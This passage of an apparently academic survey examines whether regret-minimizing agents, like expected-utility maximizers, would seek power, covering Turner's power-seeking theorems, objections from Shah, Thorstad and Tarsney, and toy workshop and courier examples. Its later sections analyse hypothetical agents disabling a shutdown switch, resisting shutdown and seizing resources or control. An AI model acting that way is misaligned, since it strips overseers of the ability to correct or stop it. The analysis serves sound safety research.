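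For the lake over 10,000 rounds, Exp3 with batches of 25 has a policy regret of at most about 1,233 points. Always grabbing has a policy regret of about 3,000, so batched Exp3 must grab in fewer than half of the rounds on average. Over only 100 rounds, the best bound is about 57, which is too loose to rule out always grabbing, since that has a policy regret of just 29.5.

Arora and colleagues left open whether Exp3 might do well without batches. It can't in the lake example, because its external regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 167, so it chooses restraint in at most about 830 of them. Its policy regret is therefore at least 2,750.

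Minimizing regret can be impractical even when the opponent reacts only to recent rounds. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) studies games in which the outcome depends on recent play. In these games, no algorithm can minimize regret against an opponent that reacts to the full history. If the opponent reacts to at least one past round but no more than a fixed number, low regret is possible, but no efficient algorithm achieves it unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are the same.

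### Repeated policy regret

A fixed action is a weak standard in repeated games, where a good strategy usually depends on what the other player has done. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, allow the comparison strategy to react to the history and to change over time. Their repeated policy regret is

max (expected total payoff of another strategy against the same opponents' strategies) − the agent's expected total payoff

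The maximum is over an allowed set of strategies. The opponents keep the same rules for choosing moves, but their moves may differ because the agent has behaved differently.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the change. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Players with vanishing external regret again end up defecting, and here they get about 0.2 each per round.

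If both players use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they each earn 0.6 per round. Each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against a cooperator would have paid 1. But a player who defected once and then returned to cooperating would earn 1 and then 0, less than the 1.2 from cooperating twice. Permanent defection would earn 20.8 over 100 rounds instead of 60. The only profitable change is to defect in the last round, which gains 0.4, so total repeated policy regret stays at 0.4 however long the game lasts.

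This standard allows cooperation but doesn't require it. If both players always defect, neither could earn more with any other strategy, so they have no repeated policy regret either.

Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can't keep this regret low in general without three restrictions:

- The comparison strategy must not change too much over the game. Otherwise it could guess every toss in a coin game correctly, while an opponent who can predict the agent's probabilities holds the agent to half.
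- The comparison strategy must not have perfect recall. A strategy that never changes could still use the length of the history as a clock and give a different prepared answer in each round.
- The opponents must not have perfect recall.

The proof for the last restriction uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra moves and plays one of them in round 1 as a signal. In round 2, the opponent copies the agent's opening move if it played the first signal, and does the opposite if it played the second. It then repeats its round 2 move forever. Since the opponent knows how likely the agent is to open with cooperation, it can choose the signal that makes it defect forever with probability at least one half. With payoffs from 0 to 4, the agent then averages at most 2.5 per round, while an agent that opened with the right move could average at least 3.

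This opponent looks back only one round, but its own last move carries information forward from earlier rounds, so limiting the length of its memory isn't enough. Liu and colleagues therefore require that the influence of older events fade exponentially. If two histories share the same last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1.

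Three proposed methods reduce repeated policy regret. The first assumes access to a procedure that solves difficult optimization problems, which may take too much computing power in practice. The second minimizes a simpler "local" regret, in which the comparison strategy differs from the agent's in only one round at a time. This makes the problem linear and lets the agent improve its strategy by gradient descent. The third applies when opponents change their strategies slowly. It treats the last few rounds as the state of the environment and optimizes how often each combination of recent history and next move occurs. The number of rounds it needs to bring average regret below ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the regret takes at least 16 times as many rounds.

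The conditions are strict. For two players, the theorem for local regret requires a γ of at most 1/8. By the formula above with L = 0, even a completely different history can then change the probability of a move by a factor of at most 8/7. An opponent that cooperates 80% of the time after the agent cooperates must still cooperate at least 77% of the time after the agent defects. Tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating drops from 100% to zero, so no γ below 1 allows it. A noisy version that copies the last move 90% of the time meets the weaker condition for the third method, but not the one in the theorem for local regret. After each round, the second and third methods also use the opponents' full strategies, including what they would have done after histories that didn't occur.

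Liu and colleagues tested the local version on the Stag Hunt. Two players earn 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. The game has one equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare, but stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time. In each of 10,000 runs, the players started with random strategies and learned for 100,000 iterations, with memories of one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues report that the players reached the stag equilibrium more often as a result. Since both players ran the same algorithm, the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would do against a different kind of learner.

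If all players have low repeated policy regret and their strategies meet some further conditions, their play is close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Low external regret leads only to equilibria of the single-round game.

### Exploiting a no-regret learner

An opponent who knows that an agent learns from past payoffs can choose its actions based on how the agent will adapt. In the following game, the learner has three actions and the opponent has two. Each cell gives the learner's payoff first.

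| Opponent's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Down | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

Suppose the learner starts with Left and always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. The opponent plays Up for 50 rounds, which gives Left a total of 5 and Middle a total of −50. It then plays Down for 50 rounds. After five of these, Left loses its lead and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now give the learner 1 per round, but its total is still negative from the first 50 rounds, so the learner stays with Right to the end. The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 45 rounds, for a total of 90.

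The learner earns zero, the same as it would have earned from the best fixed action, so it has no external regret. If the opponent instead had to commit to one mix of Up and Down, and the learner best-responded to it, the opponent couldn't earn more than zero. The opponent would have to play Up at least half the time to make Right worthwhile for the learner, and that would cancel the opponent's gains from Down.

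The payoff from committing first in this way is called the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can always get at least this much from a no-regret learner. If the learner has more than two actions and favors those with the best past averages, as Hedge does, the opponent can sometimes get more.

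Learners with no swap regret prevent the extra gain. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 45 more points, so its swap regret is large. Some no-regret algorithms also protect a buyer from a seller who sets the terms. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) constructs one that keeps the seller's revenue close to what the best ordinary auction would earn. We therefore can't infer from low external regret alone how well an agent does against a strategic opponent, because two agents can both satisfy the bound and differ greatly in how much they concede to that opponent.

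### Mistakes that can't be undone

An environment can make low policy regret impossible even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per round at its normal setting and has a faster setting that nobody has tried. The faster setting earns 1 every round in some environments, but in others it wrecks the machine, which earns nothing from then on.

If the agent first tries the faster setting in round t, its policy regret is 0.5(t − 1) where the setting is safe, because it waited, and 0.5(T − t + 1) where the setting is dangerous, because it lost all the remaining rounds. The two regrets add up to 0.5T. The sum is the same for an agent that never tries the setting, which has a regret of 0.5T where it is safe and none where it is dangerous. Over 10,000 rounds, every agent therefore has a regret of at least 2,500 in one of the two environments. Randomizing doesn't help,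 because the sum is the same for every t.

Learning doesn't help either, because the two environments look identical until the agent takes the risk. A more capable agent might infer from the machine's design whether the faster setting is safe, but then it is using knowledge that rules out one of the environments. External regret doesn't reflect the problem, because every setting yields zero once the machine is wrecked. An agent that wrecks it in the first round therefore has an external regret of only 0.5.

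Very late feedback has a similar effect, even when the agent's actions don't change its environment. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* describes a forecaster that must predict a fair coin toss once before seeing the result, the next toss 10 times, the one after that 100 times, and so on. Always giving heads a 50% chance is the best forecast, and with squared error it loses a quarter of a point per prediction. After four tosses it has lost about 278 points over 1,111 predictions. If the fourth toss lands heads, always predicting heads with certainty would have lost at most 111 points, so the 50% forecast has a regret of at least 166. Later tosses produce regret just as large relative to the number of predictions.

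One way to handle irreversible mistakes is to assume that the agent can always recover. If repairing the machine takes 10 rounds, trying the faster setting loses at most 5.5 points, which is negligible over a long run. Arora and colleagues cite a 2008 result of Ryabko and Hutter that agents can eventually learn to do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes, though the algorithm is intractable and the result gives no convergence rate. Assuming that an opponent has limited memory serves the same purpose, since an opponent that forgets a mistake can't punish it forever.

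This remedy needs no prior, but it assumes that permanent damage is impossible, much as a Bayesian would by giving such damage zero probability. The assumption usually holds in a simulator that resets after each episode. After release, an agent may be able to delete the only copy of a file or injure someone, so a regret bound that relies on resets no longer applies.

A second remedy is to restore the prior. If the agent assigns probability w to the faster setting being safe, trying it at once has an expected payoff of wT, compared with 0.5T for leaving it alone. An expected-utility maximizer tries it if w is above one half. With w at 0.6, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is still 2,000, but no other policy does better on average under that prior.

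This restores everything the regret model dropped, along with the difficulty of choosing a prior. Hedge's starting weights only affect how quickly it learns, but here an agent with w at 0.4 never tries the faster setting, so it never gets evidence that could correct a mistaken prior. The infra-Bayesian approach needs no single value for w if one hypothesis allows both environments. The most any policy can guarantee is then 0.5 per round, so an agent that leaves the setting alone has no regret by that standard.

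The third remedy is Steinhardt's proposal that the agent could ask its programmers for advice and accept a small penalty for doing so. If the penalty is 0.001 points and the programmers know whether the faster setting is safe, one question reduces the agent's regret to 0.001. The agent then doesn't need probabilities for the two environments, but it does need to know that its programmers are reliable about the actions it can't test. It must also ask before first taking any action that might be irreversible.

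Suppose an adviser is wrong 1% of the time. Following one adviser's answer gives an expected regret of at most about 50 points over 10,000 rounds, and this grows in proportion to the length of the game. If five advisers make independent errors, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases, which lowers the expected regret from errors to about 0.05 points. For longer games, the agent can keep the average regret falling by asking slightly more advisers. But advisers who all learned from the same faulty manual will tend to make the same mistake, and asking more of them won't reveal the mistake.

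## Whether low regret leads to power-seeking

An agent that wrecks its machine or empties its lake lowers its own payoffs. Many people who worry about advanced AI are more concerned about the opposite case, an agent that protects its future payoffs by gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. Their argument usually starts from coherence and has four steps:

1. Capable systems avoid dominated strategies, so they behave as if they maximize expected utility.
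2. Their utility functions express goals about the world, such as curing a disease or making paperclips.
3. Resources and continued operation help with most such goals, so the systems pursue both.
4. They pursue them far enough to take control away from people.

Only the first step clearly depends on the agent having a prior.

| Step | Does the agent need a prior? | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
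| 1. Coherence to expected utility | Yes | Preferences that satisfy the axioms |
| 2. Utility to goals about the world | No | Payoffs that depend on the state of the world, not on the agent's own movements |
| 3. Goals to resources and survival | Not if it knows how its environment works | Good performance over many rounds |
| 4. Resources to control over people | Not if it knows how its environment works | Payoffs that give little weight to what people lose |

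Step 3 requires the agent to know what resources will do for it. Richens and colleagues proved, without assuming any axioms of rationality, that low regret on enough multi-step goals implies this knowledge. We could therefore try to make the argument from step 2 onward with a payoff function and a regret bound.

### Shah's objection to the second step

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that the first step gives no support to the second. He describes a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. Each maximizes a utility function that gives a point for doing exactly what that agent does, and nobody can exploit them with a series of trades. But none has a goal in the ordinary sense or would gather resources.

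The twitching robot could even be intelligent. Part of it might predict the world accurately and work out how to change it, without affecting the robot's movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build this robot, but that is a fact about AI developers and doesn't follow from coherence.

The objection works because the utility function may rank complete histories, including the agent's own actions. If it ranks only snapshots of the world, the theory rules out more behavior, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function has this form. He would expect a system that explicitly represents its utility function to have goals, because such a function has to be fairly simple. He also points out that Omohundro's argument for resource-seeking assumes goals, since Omohundro defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them.

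In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace accepts the logical point but argues that coherence still creates some pressure toward goals. Suppose a system trades red balls for blue ones at inconsistent rates, sometimes ten to one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes coherent, it will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than come to prefer the exact sequence of trades it made. It will then waste less and work more consistently toward having balls. This pressure acts on a system only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it, prefers to avoid the loss and can change its own preferences. Grace says the pressure might often be too weak to matter.

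Shah's examples don't count against the regret model if someone specifies the payoffs first. If the payoff is the number of parcels delivered, for instance, the twitching robot has high regret. But a regret bound gives no reason to expect payoffs of this kind, so step 2 depends on what developers want from their systems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says developers will probably build increasingly goal-directed systems, because a system that can carry out complex plans can replace human labor.

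### Why optimal policies keep options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the first formal theory of how optimal policies tend to behave. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

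V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off forever or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while each state in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

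Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favor by taking any reward function and counting the ways to reassign its rewards to different states. Suppose two moves lead to separate regions, and the options in one region include a relabeled copy of all the options in the other. The researchers prove that at least as many reassignments favor the region with more options as favor the other.

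They also show that, for any given state, most reassignments lead an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward not to settle there. An agent can't leave the off state once it enters, so most reassignments give it a reason to stay on. Similarly, avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man is best under most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's real score.

The average over reward functions resembles a prior and can represent an observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants. It isn't the agent's own prior, since the agent knows both the rewards and how the environment works.

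The tendency has exceptions. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about its next reward, and a move that leads to many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one that leads to few. Seeking power can be a detour even for a patient agent. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the move toward more power is optimal only a third of the time.

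Options also add little power if the agent can't find them. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the one action that leads to an excellent outcome among an astronomical number of useless ones. Turner and colleagues define a second kind of power, based on the policies the agent can actually produce. Under this definition, a state with fewer options can have more power if those options are easier to find.

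### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this result holds for agents whose choices are retargetable, even if they aren't optimal. Retargetable means roughly that whenever the agent chooses from a small set of outcomes, some reassignment of the payoffs would make it choose from a larger set.

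In their example, Pac-Man can die immediately or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| How the agent chooses | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest payoff | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantal response | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among payoffs of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

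The tendency to survive arises because two of the three outcomes require survival and the agent treats all three alike. It doesn't come from competence, since an agent that deliberately picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that picks the best. An agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever the payoffs, isn't retargetable. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, a retargetable agent is at least as likely to choose from the larger set under at least n/(n + 1) of the payoff reassignments.

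In machine learning, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards cannot make it train a policy that does. A better algorithm could train a policy to fetch either a key in that room or a sword several rooms away, depending on which earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training processes will become more retargetable as they improve.

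If a training process produces a low-regret policy for every payoff function, each policy has to pursue whichever outcome is best under its payoff function, as long as the other outcomes are worse by more than the allowed regret. When the differences are smaller, the process can produce the same behavior whatever the payoffs.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results don't establish the fourth step. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that AI systems want power so much that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

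He also thinks the theorems concern the wrong kind of power. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to help people or save whales also benefits from that ability. Resistance to shutdown would make a hostile system harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the system would be hostile. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

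Thorstad next objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Then we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are worth about the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. The same would be true of the number of states it could reach by avoiding shutdown.

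Finally, Thorstad argues that we can't learn which reward functions training is likely to produce by counting the possible ones. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery attractive. If blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of reassigning the values would make some crime his best choice, but this doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He expects that even an imperfectly trained superintelligent system could learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

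As evidence that language models understand such things, he reports that when he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This is some evidence that a model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weak evidence about what an agent would do while carrying out a long task on its own.

Thorstad also reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that superintelligent agents may favor keeping their options open. Gallow doubts that they would therefore disempower people, since doing so might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that leans toward keeping its options open also need not make them as secure as possible.

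Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so the reassignments aren't equally likely, but they think it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, notes that both criticize the case for power-seeking without claiming to prove the opposite. In the argument he reconstructs, a default tendency toward power matters because developers can't be very confident before deployment that training has removed it. He is unsure how hard it will be to remove.

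Tarsney's results partly support each side. He studies an agent whose utility function we don't know, and treats every reassignment of utilities to outcomes as equally likely. Under several definitions, power is then useful for most goals, but none of these definitions can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent can have outcome B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. The coin toss is better in two of three cases if only one outcome is good, but B is better in two of three cases if two outcomes are good. So we can't say which choice gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

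The problem is smaller when an agent has a chance at nearly absolute power. If one option lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes, no utility function ranks another option higher. Power-seeking is therefore easiest to predict in the situations that worry people most. Tarsney assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is skeptical of the usual argument that agents must do so to avoid sure losses.

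### Replacing optimality with low regret

Suppose a courier can turn left onto a street with one customer or right onto a street with nine, and has time to serve only one. Each customer's payment is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the courier knows all ten payments before turning. Each customer is equally likely to pay the most, so an optimal courier turns right 90% of the time.

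Now suppose that the courier may have a regret of up to 0.2. It has to turn right only if the best payment there, m, is more than 0.2 above the payment on the left. For a given m above 0.2, the probability of this is m − 0.2. The highest of nine payments has a density of 9m⁸, so the overall probability is

∫ (m − 0.2) · 9m⁸ dm, for m from 0.2 to 1

This comes to almost exactly 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The courier has to turn left in about 1% of cases and may go either way in the rest.

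| Allowed regret | Must turn right | Must turn left | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 1% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.01% | 60% |

The bound allows either turn in the free cases. A courier that turns left whenever it may goes right 70% of the time, while one that turns right whenever it may does so 99% of the time, more often than the optimal courier. A courier that picks at random among all customers within 0.2 of the best goes right 90% of the time, because it treats the ten customers alike. Tolerance for regret therefore allows an agent to seek power less, but a designer would still have to build in the preference for turning left.

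Adding customers strengthens the requirement only slightly. With 999 customers on the right, an optimal courier turns right 99.9% of the time, but one with an allowed regret of 0.2 has to turn right only 79.9% of the time.

The example also illustrates Thorstad's point about Dreamland, because the 90% figure depends on payments that vary independently. If all nine customers on the right pay the same amount, an optimal courier turns right only half the time, and one with an allowed regret of 0.2 has to turn right in only 32% of cases.

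### What each comparator class requires

So far we have compared the courier's outcome with the best of all ten, taking into account that its first turn determines which customers it can reach. Many regret bounds use a weaker comparison.

Suppose an agent runs a workshop for 100 rounds. In each round it can work, which earns 0.5, or spend the round acquiring a second machine, which earns nothing. Once it has the second machine, work earns 1 per round. An agent that acquires the machine in the first round and then works earns 99. One that always works earns 50, and its regret depends on the comparison:

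| Comparator class | Payoffs held as they were | Counting the machine's effect on later payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always work or always acquire | 0 | 0 |
| Every sequence of actions | 0 | 49 |

Failing to gain resources adds to an agent's regret only if the comparison counts what those resources would have earned and the comparison class includes a policy that acquires and then uses them. External regret against fixed actions meets neither condition.

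Minimizing external regret even discourages investment. The agent that acquires the machine first has an external regret of 0.5, because it would have earned 0.5 by working in that round. This is negligible for one round, but if an agent keeps spending a tenth of its rounds on new equipment, its external regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, however rich it becomes. An agent with vanishing external regret therefore can't invest steadily in this way.

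The agent can still take resources that give immediate reward, as the fishing boat did when it emptied the lake. This harms everyone else who uses the lake, even though the regret bound doesn't make the agent seek power for later use.

Shutdown works the same way. Suppose the operators switch off the workshop agent after ten rounds, when it has earned 5 points. Every action then yields zero points, so the agent's external regret stays at zero. If it could have spent one round disabling the switch and worked for the other 99, it would have earned 49.5 points. Its policy regret is 44.5 if the comparator class includes that plan.

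A designer could leave that plan out of the class. An agent that accepts shutdown would then have zero regret, and one that disables the switch would have a regret of −44.5, so both would satisfy the bound. A regret bound only limits how badly an agent may do, so it can't rule out an action that does better. The way the agent works may still rule it out. Hedge, for example, only takes actions from its own list, so it won't disable the switch unless an action on the list does that.

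### Small losses, horizons and irreversible moves

The allowed regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so even a small gain per round eventually exceeds it. Suppose extra resources would add 0.01 points per round, and an agent keeps its policy regret within the bound that Hedge guarantees for external regret. Over 1,000 rounds, the resources are worth 10 points and the bound is about 19, so the agent can ignore them. Over 10,000 rounds, they are worth 100 points and the bound is about 59, so ignoring them would put the agent over the bound.

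How much an agent gains from extra resources also depends on its payoff function. If an agent gets a point for each parcel it delivers on time and already delivers 99% of them, extra resources can add at most 0.01 points per parcel. An agent that gets a point for every paperclip in existence has no such limit, so a regret bound that requires payoffs in a known range doesn't apply to it. The regret-minimization model is therefore least informative about the kind of goal that features in the most extreme scenarios.

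Short horizons weaken the argument under both models. In the workshop, acquiring the machine is worthwhile only if the game lasts more than two rounds or, in a game with no end, if γ is above one half. Taking control of an economy would take much longer to become worthwhile. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may also know too little about its environment to plan a takeover.

Like trying the machine's untested faster setting, trying to seize control risks a permanent loss, because operators who defeat the attempt may shut the agent down for good. If the agent can't tell in advance whether it would succeed, the regret model again doesn't predict whether it will try. An agent that prepares for the worst case won't try if it can count on a decent payoff without seizing control. But if shutdown would permanently end its payoffs, the same caution gives it a reason to resist being shut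 down.

Steinhardt suggests that agents ask their programmers about risky actions. An agent that relies on their advice to keep its regret low would lose a source of advice by getting rid of them. This gives it a reason to keep them available, though not to leave them in charge.

### Whose payoffs they are

In the regret model, the payoffs usually come from whoever trains or tests the agent. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward function may not describe the goals of the policy it produces, because rewards adjust the network during training without guaranteeing that it will pursue reward elsewhere. The mouse that learned to run to the corner had low regret in nearly all of its training mazes. Similarly, a system could have low regret on short tasks that never reward gathering resources and still acquire a long-term goal for which resources are useful, and the regret bound would not reveal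 that goal.

We therefore can't rule out power-seeking from bounds on training payoffs, or infer it from coherence. Bales suggests that finding out what goals, if any, an AI system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than finding the right formal model of how it makes decisions. The power-seeking argument supports this view, because its second and fourth steps depend almost entirely on what the system's goals are.

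### Which steps survive

The regret model starts with a payoff function, so using it instead of the expected-utility model makes the first step unnecessary. But the change also removes the argument's most ambitious claim, that intelligence alone would give a system goals. Shah's objection had already undermined that claim within the expected-utility model, so losing it weakens the argument only slightly.

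The third step holds for agents with long horizons, payoffs that depend on the world, and low policy regret against a class that includes gaining resources and using them. These agents have to seek resources whenever the gain exceeds their allowed regret. The third step fails for agents known only to have low external regret against fixed actions, which is the guarantee Hedge provides and the one researchers have mostly tested in language models. But a capable agent that runs a business or a research project over several months would need to meet the stronger standard to do its job well, so the weaker guarantee gives little reassurance about such agents.

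The fourth step depends on how much harm to people counts in the payoffs, whichever model we use. Suppose the second machine in the workshop belongs to someone else, and the payoff function deducts 50 points for taking it. Taking the machine then earns 49 points and working without it earns 50, so an optimal agent doesn't take it. If the deduction is only 40, taking the machine earns 59 points. An optimal agent then takes it, and any agent must do the same to keep its policy regret below 9.
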